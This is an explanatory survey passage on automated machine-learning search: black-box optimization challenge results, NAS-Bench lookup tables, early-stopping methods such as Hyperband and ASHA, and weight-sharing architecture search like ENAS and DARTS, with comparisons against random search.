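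| Entry | Mean score | Median score | Random trials for the same mean | Ratio to 128 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (winner) | 93.5 | 99.2 | 15,512 | 121 |
| NVIDIA | 92.9 | 98.6 | 12,089 | 94 |
| TuRBO, default settings | 88.9 | 98.9 | 2,756 | 22 |
| Scikit-Optimize, default settings | 88.1 | 96.1 | 2,114 | 17 |
| Hyperopt (TPE), default settings | 82.4 | 93.5 | 477 | 3.7 |
| pycma (evolutionary), default settings | 78.7 | 95.3 | 220 | 1.7 |
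| Random search | 75.8 | 88.7 | 128 | 1 |

Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and every team in the top 20 used some kind of surrogate. This is the strongest evidence in the literature on automated search that a program can choose experiments better than chance. Every trial trained a model in full, so none of the gain came from scoring candidates with less compute. The designers had never seen the problems, so they could not have fitted their entries to them.

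The ratio depends heavily on the method. TPE, one of the best-known options, saved a factor of less than four with its default settings. The three packages that rely on evolution saved factors between 1.2 and 2.3. This is unsurprising with so few trials, because a population of 100, like the one in Real and colleagues' search, would have used most of the budget before the first mutation.

All of the top ten teams combined several methods. NVIDIA's entry took half its candidates from TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimization that concentrates on a region around the best result, and half from Scikit-Optimize, a more conventional package. The combination had a ratio of 94, while its two parts had ratios of 22 and 17. In a median run TuRBO did about as well as the winner, 98.9 against 99.2, but its mean was nearly five points lower because some of its runs went badly. This suggests that NVIDIA's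 combination did better because it protected against those failures. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes from the challenge that combinations and methods that learn across problems tended to beat single optimizers.

Learning across problems helped even more once the organizers revealed the hyperparameters' names and reran the entries. The AutoML.org team could then start from settings that had worked on similar problems, and it scored 94.8. Random search would need 219 times as many trials to match that score.

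The tasks limit how far these ratios generalize. The organizers chose the hyperparameters and their ranges, and their printed example, a support vector machine problem, has only three numerical settings, one of which varies by just a factor of ten. Three numbers are much easier for a surrogate to model than the layout of a neural network. The scores also come from validation data, so part of the gain could disappear on a test set.

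### Why 121 times fewer trials can mean slightly better results

The third numerical column of the table above gives the number of trials random search needs to reach each mean score, so it also shows how random search's best score improves with more trials. That score rises from 75.8 after 128 trials to 82.4 after 477 and 88.9 after 2,756. Gaining another 4.6 points takes 12,756 more trials.

The curve flattens for two reasons. The best of *n* random draws lands, on average, in the top 1/(*n* + 1) of the search space, so moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% takes about ten times as many draws. Candidates near the top also usually differ little in quality, so the extra draws improve the score only slightly. Where the curve is almost flat, a small lead in score therefore corresponds to a very large saving in trials.

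Suppose a typical random draw has an error of 10% and the best known settings have 8%. At the challenge's average scores, random search would end at 8.48% and the winner at 8.13%, a difference of 0.35 percentage points. Random search would need 15,512 trials to reach 8.13%, 121 times as many as the winner. Somebody who would run 128 trials with either method gains the 0.35 points. The winner's method gives the 121-fold saving only to somebody who needs 8.13% and would otherwise have run random search until it got there.

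### Tables of pre-trained architectures

Very few groups could compare architecture search strategies the way Real and colleagues did, because each run took 3,150 GPU-days. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every architecture in a small search space in advance, which lets researchers simulate a search by looking up each candidate's score in a table. Each lookup takes milliseconds, so they can repeat the simulated search hundreds of times.

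Their space contains cells with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation, which gives about 423,000 distinct architectures. They trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs, with the same settings. This took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

Because the table is complete, it also shows how hard the best architectures are to find. Most of the architectures have a test accuracy above 90%, and the best has 94.32%, against 93.12% for a cell modelled on ResNet, a standard human design. Only a dozen architectures are statistically indistinguishable from the best, and a random draw finds one about once in 50,000 attempts. But good architectures are close together. Accuracies remain correlated between architectures up to about six small changes apart, and 35% of the space lies within six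 changes of one of the top dozen. Evolution exploits this regularity when it mutates a good parent.

In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) built a smaller table of 15,625 architectures with scores on three image data sets, including ImageNet-16-120, a reduced version of ImageNet with tiny images and 120 classes. They ran several strategies 500 times each, using only CIFAR-10 during the search, and looked up the winners' average test accuracy on all three data sets.

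| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| BOHB | 93.61% | 70.85% | 44.42% |
| ResNet (human design) | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Best in the table | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

Evolution beat random search by 0.22 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 0.80 and 0.97 on the other two datasets. Each gain is about a third of the gap between random search and the best architecture available. The difference is far too consistent over 500 runs to be luck. But each method's results on CIFAR-10 vary by about 0.3 points from run to run, so if they are roughly normally distributed, a single evolutionary search beats a single random search only about two times in three.

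Adaptive choice did not always help. BOHB, which combines a model similar to TPE with early stopping, finished slightly behind random search, though Dong and Yang warn that some methods may have had unsuitable settings. On CIFAR-10, ResNet beat the average result of every strategy. Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search ranked in the same order as on NAS-Bench-101, which Dong and Yang take as tentative evidence that the ranking generalizes. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on Bayesian optimization over discrete choices, still includes both tables among its benchmark problems.

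### Are the tables too easy?

Local search is about the simplest adaptive strategy. It starts from a random architecture, tries every neighbour (an architecture that differs by one operation or connection), moves to the best one, and repeats until no neighbour is better. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, implemented it in five lines of code. On NAS-Bench-101, they used a variant that moves as soon as it finds a better neighbour. With 300 trials, this variant did about as well as Bayesian optimization. When they averaged each architecture's three training runs to reduce noise, the variant beat every other method they tested, including regularized evolution.

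Noise makes local search much less likely to find the best architecture, because a lucky score can make an ordinary architecture look better than all its neighbours and stop the search there. One experiment ran local search from each of the 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201. Using averaged scores instead of single, noisy ones reduced the number of stopping points from 55 to 21 and raised the share of searches that reached the best architecture from 6.7% to 47%.

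One could conclude that the elaborate strategies are unnecessary, or that the tables are too easy to show the strategies' advantages. In a blog post on an early version of the work, *Local Search is State of the Art for Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks*, the researchers leaned towards the second view. They had also tried local search on the space used by DARTS, a popular search method. That space has about 10¹⁸ architectures, and local search did worse than random search there.

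Later results undercut that argument. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) replaced training in the DARTS space with a model that predicts an architecture's accuracy, which made long searches practical. When local search ran for about ten times as long, it went from the worst method to one of the best. White, Nolen and Savani also found that the variant of local search they had used on NAS-Bench-101 matched Bayesian optimization on the same predicted scores after only 300 trials. Both results depend on predicted accuracies, which may well vary more smoothly between similar architectures than measured accuracies do, making local search easier.

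Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, independently reached a similar conclusion when they searched for networks that were accurate and needed little computation to run. On NAS-Bench-101 they found negligible differences between the methods, including random search. On two new tables of about 200,000 architectures each, random search was clearly the worst, while local search nearly matched two evolutionary algorithms. Part of the reason is that random draws rarely produce a small network. In these tables a network gets smaller when some of its 14 positions hold an empty cell, and a random draw leaves any given position empty only one time in three.

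These tables are easy in that adaptive strategies all do about equally well on them, and on NAS-Bench-101 random search does about as well too. The success of local search is not evidence for random choice, because local search is itself adaptive. It suggests that most of what an adaptive strategy can gain in these spaces comes from simply looking near candidates that have already done well. The tables are much less informative about searches whose budget runs out early. On NAS-Bench-201, 300 trials cover 2% of the architectures and are enough for at least two climbs of average length to a local optimum. In a space of 10¹⁸ architectures, a search may have to stop before it finishes its first climb.

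## Early stopping: successive halving, Hyperband and ASHA

Evolution and Bayesian optimization save compute by choosing better candidates, but in their standard form they give every candidate the same amount of training, even one that is clearly failing after a few epochs. Early-stopping methods rank candidates on short training runs and give longer runs only to the leaders. In their basic form, they draw all candidates at random and use the scores only to decide which runs continue, so the saving comes from less training per candidate.

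### Successive halving

Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar proposed successive halving for tuning hyperparameters in 2015, and the later methods all build on it. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, use a version with a reduction factor η (eta), which keeps one candidate in η at each cut instead of one in two:

1. Draw *n* candidates at random and train each for a small number of units, *r*.
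2. Rank them by validation error, keep the best 1/η and drop the rest.
3. Train each survivor for η times as many units as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the survivors have trained for the maximum, *R*.

A unit can be an epoch, a batch of training examples or a number of input features. Each round of training is a rung.

In the standard example, *R* is 81 epochs and η is 3. The search trains 81 candidates for 1 epoch, the best 27 for 3, the best 9 for 9, the best 3 for 27 and the last one for 81. Each rung uses 81 epochs in total, because the number of candidates falls to a third as the epochs per candidate triple. The five rungs therefore use 405 epochs, as many as five full runs. Training all 81 candidates to the end would take 6,561, or 16.2 times as many. If the search saves each network's weights and resumes from them, it needs only 297.

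Dropping a candidate early is safe only if its score is already close to its final value. Suppose two candidates will end at 10% and 12% error. Their order is certain once both scores are within one percentage point of their final values, which is half the gap between them. For candidates that will end at 10% and 10.2%, the scores have to be within a tenth of a point, and that usually takes much more training. Most poor candidates are a long way behind, so successive halving can drop them after very little training and keep the long runs for the few that are hard to tell apart.

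Li and colleagues prove how much compute successive halving can save. If a search needs *n* random candidates to have a good chance of including an excellent one, training them all takes about *n* × *R* units of compute. Successive halving takes only about *n* + *R*, multiplied by some logarithmic terms, provided that scores settle quickly relative to how rare excellent candidates are. If scores settle very slowly, it also takes about *n* × *R*, because the search cannot safely drop any candidate until the end.

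### Many short runs or a few long ones

Successive halving leaves the user to choose *n*, the number of starting candidates, and this choice can determine whether the search works. With a total of 405 epochs, the user could start 81 candidates and drop two-thirds after a single epoch, or train five candidates to the end and drop none. The first plan is better if good candidates are rare and stand out early, and the second if most candidates are decent and the differences between them take a long time to appear. Users usually don't know which case applies before running the search.

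Hyperband, the method that Li and colleagues built, avoids the choice by trying several values of *n* in turn. Each run of successive halving is a bracket. For *R* = 81 and η = 3 there are five of them:

| Bracket | Candidates × epochs at each rung | Total epochs | Equivalent full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 × 1, 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 405 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 324 | 4 |
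| 2 | 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 243 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 × 27, 2 × 81 | 324 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 × 81 | 405 | 5 |

The whole cycle costs 1,701 epochs, or 21 full runs. Hyperband uses them to try 128 candidates and train ten of them fully, whereas random search would try 21 and train them all fully. (The pseudocode in the same paper would start 34, 15 and 8 candidates in the three middle brackets, which brings their costs closer to 405.)

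Li and colleagues ran these five brackets on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, tuning its learning rate, batch size and numbers of filters. Over 70 repetitions of the experiment, bracket 3, which was not the most aggressive, did best on average. Hyperband did nearly as well without the best bracket having to be known in advance, and it did better than random search.

The hedge also limits how badly Hyperband can do. Bracket 0 stops nothing early, so it is ordinary random search, and it gets at least a fifth of the budget. Hyperband is therefore at most about five times slower than random search, even if every early score is misleading. This factor is the number of brackets, which grows only with the logarithm of *R*. A maximum of 6,561 epochs, for example, would need nine brackets.

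### Measured speed-ups

Li and colleagues compared Hyperband with random search and three established Bayesian packages: SMAC, TPE and Spearmint, which uses Gaussian processes. In the deep-learning tests, they also included a version of SMAC that stops unpromising runs early. The resource that Hyperband limited varied by task.

| Task | What Hyperband cut back | Speed-up over random search |
|---|---|---|
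| Convolutional network on three image data sets | Training iterations | Over 20 |
| Kernel classifier on CIFAR-10 | Training examples | 70 |
| Simpler kernel classifier with three hyperparameters | Input features | 6 |
| Automatic choice of model on 117 data sets | Training examples | None of significance |

The first task is closest to the searches in the earlier sections. It had eight hyperparameters, and each search could use the equivalent of 50 full training runs. The researchers ran every method ten times, which took more than a year of GPU time in total. On CIFAR-10, Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as every other method tested. On a set of rotated digits, it was more than ten times as fast as the standard Bayesian methods and five times as fast as SMAC with early stopping. On photographs of house numbers, it found good settings sooner, but the Bayesian methods were competitive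 by the end, and SMAC with early stopping beat it.

Hyperband's best CIFAR-10 network had a test error of 17.0% after retraining on the combined training and validation data. The best human result with the same architecture was 18%. An earlier paper on Bayesian optimization had reported 15.0%, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce that figure even after the paper's authors sent them the best settings.

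The speed-ups vary for reasons that the cost formula makes clear. If training time is proportional to the number of units, the largest possible speed-up of the most aggressive bracket over random search is

$$\frac{R}{\lfloor \log_\eta R \rfloor + 1}$$

This gives 81/5 = 16.2 in the standard example and about 50 with the settings in most of the experiments. The kernel classifier could exceed 50 because its training time grows with the square of the number of examples, so a quarter of the data takes only a sixteenth of the time. Hyperband scored more than 250 candidates in the first 20 minutes of that task, while each competing method scored three. Hyperband gained little on the task with three hyperparameters because random search covers such a small space quickly.

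On the 117 data sets, many models trained in a few seconds, so a shorter run saved almost no time once the program had loaded the data. On the larger data sets, the one-hour limit allowed only a handful of candidates. Hyperband ranked slightly ahead of random search on test error but behind the Bayesian methods. It ranked first on a subset of 21 data sets where using an eighth of the data made training at least three times as fast.

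### Random search with twice the budget

Li and colleagues also included random search with double the budget of every other method. This is a useful baseline because random trials don't depend on one another, so adding a second machine doubles the number that can run in the same time. A method that can't beat this baseline improves on ordinary random search by no more than a second machine would.

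The standard Bayesian methods had trouble with this test. On the three image data sets, only Hyperband and SMAC with early stopping consistently did better than doubled random search. Hyperband was competitive with SMAC and TPE on the kernel classifier. It ranked first on the 117 data sets, but nearly all the differences in test error from ordinary random search were under half a percentage point. The Bayesian methods were also at a disadvantage there, because the search space had 110 hyperparameters, far too many to model well from an hour of trials, and the researchers had switched off a feature that starts the Bayesian search from settings that worked on similar data sets.

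These results seem to conflict with the 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge, in which even TPE with default settings beat random search given twice as many trials. But the challenge allowed 128 trials on problems that were much smaller, at least in the printed example, and the number of trials matters a great deal for any method that learns what to propose.

### ASHA: removing the wait between rungs

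Successive halving cannot choose which candidates to drop until every candidate on the rung has finished. This wastes no time on a single machine, but on a cluster one slow candidate can hold up all the others. If nine machines each train one candidate, and eight finish in ten minutes while the last takes an hour, eight machines sit idle for fifty minutes.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) removed the wait with the asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*. The lead author is Liam Li, not Lisha Li, who led the work on Hyperband. When a machine becomes free, the program searches the rungs from the top down for a candidate that is in the best 1/η of its rung's results so far and has not yet moved up. It trains that candidate for longer, or starts a new random candidate on the bottom rung if it finds none.

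ASHA promotes some candidates too soon. With η = 3, once three candidates have finished, it promotes the best of them. If the next three all do better, the promoted candidate is fourth out of six and should not have moved up. Liam Li and colleagues estimate that the number of such mistakes on the bottom rung is about the square root of the number of candidates. By that estimate, about 10 of the 33 promotions from a rung of 100 candidates are mistakes, compared with about 100 of the 3,333 promotions from a rung of 10,000. The *Asynchronous Successive Halving* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes the effect on results as modest, partly because candidates often keep much the same order from one rung to the next.

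With one machine, ASHA did about as well as ordinary successive halving on two CIFAR-10 tuning tasks, so the early promotions did no noticeable harm. With 25 machines, it reached a good result on the harder task in under 25 minutes, compared with about 700 minutes on one machine. ASHA had its largest advantage over the version that waits on this task, where a full run took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. It also beat the version that waits when the candidates were architectures.

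The largest test used 500 machines to tune a language network. ASHA reached a perplexity below 80 about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, and its best network had a perplexity of 76.6, against a published 78.4 for a network of the same kind. But the researchers ran Vizier without its early-stopping rule because the code had a bug. They say such rules make Vizier about three times as fast, so a working version might have closed most of the gap.

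### Replacing random proposals with learned ones

*BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) combines Hyperband, which reduces the compute used per candidate, with Bayesian optimization, which chooses better candidates. It keeps Hyperband's brackets but replaces most of the random draws with proposals from a model like TPE. Unlike the original TPE, this model estimates the density of all the hyperparameters jointly, so it handles combinations of settings better.

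BOHB collects scores from training runs of different lengths and fits its model to the longest runs for which it has enough results. These are very short at first, but BOHB refits the model to longer runs as the search continues, so it can recover from wrong conclusions based on early scores. A fixed share of its proposals is always random, which preserves a weaker form of Hyperband's guarantee. With five brackets and one random proposal in three, BOHB would be at most fifteen times slower than random search.

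Falkner and colleagues tuned six hyperparameters of a simple neural network on six data sets. They used a model to predict scores instead of training each network, so they could repeat each search many times. Early on, Hyperband and BOHB were indistinguishable, and Hyperband was about three times as fast as random search. TPE and Gaussian processes started slowly but overtook Hyperband in every case. By the end, random search had almost caught up with Hyperband, while BOHB had reached Hyperband's final quality in a hundredth of the time.

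The gain therefore came from early stopping at small budgets and from learned proposals at large ones. In Falkner and colleagues' conference poster, TPE did no better than random search until about 30 full evaluations. This probably explains much of why the Bayesian methods struggled against random search with twice the budget. Li and colleagues' image searches had a budget of 50 full runs, which left only about 20 after that point.

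The figure of 100 has the same weakness as the challenge's 121, since Hyperband's results hardly improve late in a search. BOHB's speed-up over Hyperband was also comparable to the speed-up of TPE and Gaussian processes over random search, which is a more informative finding. Better proposals added about as much with early stopping as without it, so the savings from better proposals and from early stopping do not simply duplicate each other.

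Results were more mixed in tests with real training. When Falkner and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of a reinforcement-learning program, BOHB found much better settings than Hyperband. But on Liam Li and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 tasks, plain successive halving was competitive with BOHB when both ran on one machine. With 25 machines, BOHB finished slightly ahead of ASHA on one task but did worse than successive halving with random proposals on the other. On that second task, BOHB's model tended to propose networks that took longer to train, so BOHB completed fewer of them.

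In their last experiment, Falkner and colleagues used BOHB to tune a hand-designed network for CIFAR-10, varying only the learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size. The search took 33 GPU-days, about as much compute as 57 full training runs, and produced a test error of 2.78%. Zoph and Le's 2016 search had used thousands of GPU-days to reach 3.65%. The comparison is loose because the network tuned with BOHB used newer regularization methods. Later architecture searches did better than 2.78% with much larger networks.

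Awad, Mallik and Hutter (2021), in *DEHB*, replaced BOHB's statistical model with differential evolution, which makes new candidates by combining old ones. It picks three candidates and computes

$$v = x_1 + F\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

where *F* is a scaling factor, set to 0.5 in their experiments. If the three candidates have learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, their base-10 logarithms are −2, −3 and −4. The new value is −2 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, a learning rate of about 0.03. The program then mixes some of these new values with those of an existing candidate, and keeps the result only if it scores better. DEHB has a separate population for each length of training and takes the three parents mainly from candidates that did well in shorter runs.

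Awad and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 1,000 times over random search and up to 32 times over BOHB on hyperparameter problems. The factor of 1,000 comes from the same kind of predicted scores that Falkner and colleagues used. DEHB's advantage was clearest with many hyperparameters and with choices from a list, both of which BOHB's model handles poorly. In a benchmark with 64 hyperparameters, BOHB needed many more samples before it could start using its model.

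### When early scores mislead

All of these methods fail in the same way if learning curves cross, meaning that one candidate leads after a short run and another after a long one. Successive halving can then drop the eventual winner on the first rung. Awad and colleagues point out that repeating the search does not help, because it would drop the same candidate every time, however large the budget.

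The best value of some hyperparameters changes with the amount of training data. A decision tree can usefully be deeper when it has more data, so a search that begins with a small sample favours trees that are too shallow for the full data set. Li and colleagues recommend replacing such a hyperparameter with one whose best value changes less, such as the minimum number of examples in each leaf.

*RANK-NOSH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that about 70% of the NAS-Bench-201 architectures in the bottom half after ten epochs were still there after full training, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A search that cut the bottom half after ten epochs would therefore lose about 30% of the architectures that would have ended in the top half. If early and final scores follow a joint normal distribution, the 70% figure corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.4 between early and final rankings.

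That sounds bad, but early stopping can afford a lot of mistakes because it starts with so many more candidates. In the standard example, the most aggressive bracket starts 81 candidates for the price of five full runs. An excellent candidate has to survive four cuts. If it survives each one with probability *p*, the bracket finds more excellent candidates than random search does when

$$81p^4 > 5$$

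which holds if *p* is above about 0.5. With useless early scores, *p* would be 1/3, and the bracket would do five times worse than random search. The early scores don't have to be very accurate, then, only good enough that an excellent candidate is more likely than not to finish in the top third.

Early scores are less useful for choosing among the best architectures, as in the earlier examples of the Penn Treebank winners and the pixel-labelling networks. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation with final accuracy drops particularly steeply for scores that require no training. One such score had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with final accuracy across NAS-Bench-201 but only 0.13 among the best 1% of architectures. They used these scores only as a first filter and relied on training for finer distinctions. Their method also keeps architectures whose training it has stopped, so it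 can resume one that compares well with newer candidates. It needed about a fifth of the training epochs to match earlier methods that predict accuracy from past results.

Misleading early scores can also harm methods that use a model to propose candidates, because the model may learn to propose ones that merely start fast. In that case, BOHB can converge more slowly than ordinary Bayesian optimization, according to *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020).

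### How people use these methods

Researchers have mostly found aggressive stopping to be safe for neural networks. In nearly all of Li and colleagues' experiments, the most aggressive bracket alone did better than full Hyperband, and they wrote that in hindsight they should have run only that bracket. Liam Li and colleagues acted on this finding when they built ASHA into a commercial tuning product. Its default settings run only the three most aggressive of five brackets, and about 70% of candidates go to the bracket whose shortest runs last 1/256 of a full run. This is faster if early scores are informative, but it leaves out the bracket of full runs that Hyperband's guarantee against misleading scores depends on.

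These methods became standard parts of tuning software. Ray Tune and Optuna, two widely used libraries, both offer ASHA. *Syne Tune*, a paper on a library from Amazon, lists Hyperband and BOHB among the methods in SMAC's current version. Syne Tune's *Asynchronous Successive Halving and Hyperband* describes a simpler variant of ASHA that stops each run or lets it continue when it reaches a rung, and so never has to restart a stopped run.

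In October 2024, the survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* still described ASHA as often significantly better than the synchronous versions, citing experiments from 2020. The networks behind the speed-ups above are tiny by 2026 standards. A team that trains one very large model for months has even more to gain from stopping bad runs early, but it can't assume that early rankings are as reliable at that scale as on CIFAR-10.

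## Weight sharing: training many architectures as one network

Early stopping shortens the training of weak candidates, but the search still trains every candidate from random weights and discards the trained weights after scoring it. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, identified this waste as the main bottleneck. Their method, ENAS, keeps a single set of weights for all candidates and trains it throughout the search. Sharing weights cut a search for CIFAR-10 cells from about 2,000 GPU-days to less than one. But the shared weights are not trained for any single candidate, so a candidate's score can be misleading.

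### How ENAS works

ENAS builds one large graph that contains every architecture in the search space, so choosing an architecture means choosing a path through the graph. The version for recurrent cells has 12 nodes, each of which applies one of four functions to the output of an earlier node. Each of the 66 possible connections between nodes has its own weights, and together they provide the weights for about 10¹⁵ different cells. Any two cells that connect node 3 to node 7 use the same weights for that connection.

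A controller like Zoph and Le's picks the paths. The search alternates between two phases:

1. The controller stays fixed while the shared weights train for one pass through the training data. For each batch of examples, the controller samples one architecture, and the program updates only the weights on that path.
2. The weights stay fixed while the controller trains, typically for 2,000 steps. It samples architectures, the program scores each on one batch of validation data using the shared weights, and REINFORCE adjusts the controller.

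At the end, the controller samples several architectures, and the program scores each on a single validation batch. It then retrains only the highest-scoring one from scratch.

On CIFAR-10, ENAS found a pair of cells in 11.5 hours on one GPU. The resulting network had an error of 3.54%, compared with 3.41% for NASNet. With cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, the errors were 2.89% for ENAS and 2.65% for NASNet. The ENAS network was also larger, with 4.6 million parameters against 3.3 million. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap in error to NASNet's extra step of training many finalists before choosing one.

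On Penn Treebank, a ten-hour search produced a cell with a test perplexity of 55.8, improving on the 62.4 from 2016. This result was hard to reproduce. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) got 58.6 when they retrained the same cell with their own recipe, and 63.1 when they used the ENAS team's released code.

### Where the thousandfold saving came from

ENAS trained its shared weights for 310 epochs, about 1,300 times fewer than the NASNet search's 400,000. If each controller step scored one architecture, ENAS made 620,000 evaluations over 310 rounds of 2,000 steps, about 30 times as many as the NASNet search. Each evaluation took only one pass over a batch of validation data because the weights already existed. The saving therefore came from the human-designed evaluation method, not from sample efficiency.

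Pham and colleagues compared the controller with chance, but they trained only one random architecture from each search space, which gives little evidence about the space as a whole. The random pair of cells had an error of 6.77% on CIFAR-10, against 3.54% for the ENAS cells without cutout, and the random recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2.

They also trained the shared weights without training the controller. The resulting network had an error of 8.92%, which they took as proof that training the controller was crucial. But this error was measured with the shared weights. To measure how much random choice increases error, they would have needed to retrain an architecture picked by the untrained controller.

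### DARTS: search by gradient descent

The controller in ENAS still learns by trial and error from a single reward per architecture. DARTS (differentiable architecture search), developed by Liu and colleagues, removes the controller. It gives every connection in a cell a blend of all the available operations and learns the proportions by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the weights.

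On each connection, the blended output for an input *x* is

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

where *O* is the list of operations and each *α* is an adjustable number. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If three operations have *α* values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. All the *α*s start at zero, so every operation begins with an equal share. The image cells have 14 connections with eight options on each, including "no connection", and there are two kinds of cell. The whole search space of about 10¹⁸ architectures therefore comes down to 224 adjustable numbers.

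This is the same two-level problem that every architecture search faces, with the continuous *α* in place of a discrete architecture. Solving it exactly would mean training the weights *w* to the end after each small change in *α*. DARTS instead takes a single training step of size *ξ* and treats the result as if it were the finished weights:

$$w' = w - \xi\,\nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

It then changes *α* in the direction that lowers the validation loss at *w′*. By the chain rule, the gradient for this change is

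$$\nabla_\alpha L_{val}(w', \alpha) - \xi\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)\,\nabla_{w'} L_{val}(w', \alpha)$$

The term before the minus sign is the direct effect of changing the blend with the weights fixed. The term after it is the indirect effect, since a different blend would also have led to different weights. This second term contains a matrix with an entry for every pairing of an *α* with a weight, which is far too large to compute. DARTS instead estimates the term by shifting the weights slightly in two opposite directions and comparing the resulting gradients.

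The first-order version of DARTS sets *ξ* to zero, which removes the indirect effect and saves time. A small example from Liu and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Let *α* and *w* each be one number, with

$$L_{train} = (w - \alpha)^2, \qquad L_{val} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1$$

Training always brings *w* to *α*, which makes the validation loss (*α* − 1)², so the best choice is *α* = 1 with a loss of 0. The first-order version treats *w* as fixed, so its gradient is *w* − 2 and it stops only when *w* and *α* are both 2, where the loss is 1. With *ξ* = 0.5, the single training step takes *w* exactly to *α*, and the search reaches *α* = 1.

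At the end of the search, DARTS turns the blend into an ordinary architecture. For each node in an image cell, it keeps the two strongest operations, which must come from different earlier nodes, and deletes the rest. Liu and colleagues then discarded the weights, built a larger network from the cells and trained it from scratch. They ran the search four times and retrained each of the four results for 100 epochs to choose one.

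| CIFAR-10 networks, all trained with cutout | Test error | GPU-days of search |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A, retrained by Liu and colleagues | 2.83% | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-A, retrained by Liu and colleagues | 3.12% | 3,150 |
| ENAS, best of eight searches | 2.91% | 4 |
| Random search, best of 24 candidates | 3.29% | 4 |
| DARTS, first-order | 3.00% | 1.5 |
| DARTS, second-order | 2.76% | 4 |

These search times leave out 1 GPU-day for choosing among the four results and 1.5 for training the winner, so the second-order version took 6.5 GPU-days in all. That is still hundreds of times less than the searches of 2017 and 2018 used. On Penn Treebank, DARTS reached a test perplexity of 55.7 after 1 GPU-day of search, compared with 59.4 for the best of eight random cells.

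When Liu and colleagues trained *α* and the weights in alternation on the combined training and validation data, instead of keeping the two data sets separate, the error rose to 4.16%, worse than random search. They suspect that *α* overfitted. Most later gradient-based methods have kept the blended operations and the restriction to cells, according to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026).

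Liu and colleagues reported their 2.76% with a standard deviation of 0.09 points over ten runs. All ten runs trained the one cell they had chosen, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the outcome varies from one search to the next.

### Why shared weights can rank candidates wrongly

*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that weight sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance, for example because the best architecture may need weights with a particular structure. Some candidates can lose much more performance than others, which can make comparisons between them misleading.

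Suppose three architectures share a single weight *w*. Architecture A has a loss of (*w* − 3)², while B and C each have a loss of 1 + *w*². Trained separately, A reaches a loss of 0, and B and C reach 1. If a search trains the three equally often, the shared weight settles at *w* = 1, where their average loss is lowest. Because B and C outnumber A, the best architecture now ranks last, with a loss of 4 compared with 2 for each of the others.

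An adaptive strategy can make this worse. A controller given these scores would pick B and C more often, so they would get more of the training. The weight would then move towards 0, where A's loss is 9, and the controller's preference would appear correct.

Yu and colleagues looked for this kind of interference in 12 recurrent cells that differed only in their last node. Shared training ranked cells lower the more weight matrices they shared, with those that shared none at the top. In a similar test with image cells, the rank correlation between shared and separate training was 0.67 for cells that shared no matrices and zero or negative for those that shared two or three. Each of those groups contained only three architectures, so the individual figures are not reliable.

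### Ten searches against ten random draws

To measure how much whole searches vary, Yu and colleagues' main experiment ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO ten times each with different random seeds. NAO (neural architecture optimization) trains a network to predict accuracy from a numerical description of an architecture, then searches for descriptions with higher predicted accuracy. For comparison, they drew ten architectures at random from the same space, one per seed. They trained every resulting architecture from scratch in the same way, for 1,000 epochs on Penn Treebank and 600 on CIFAR-10.

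| Method | Penn Treebank, validation perplexity | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79% ± 0.11 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62% ± 0.23 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86% ± 0.17 |
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44% ± 0.19 |

On Penn Treebank, ENAS and DARTS were statistically indistinguishable from random sampling, and NAO was significantly worse. This is remarkable because random sampling is a much weaker baseline than random search. The random cells also varied much less than the searched ones.

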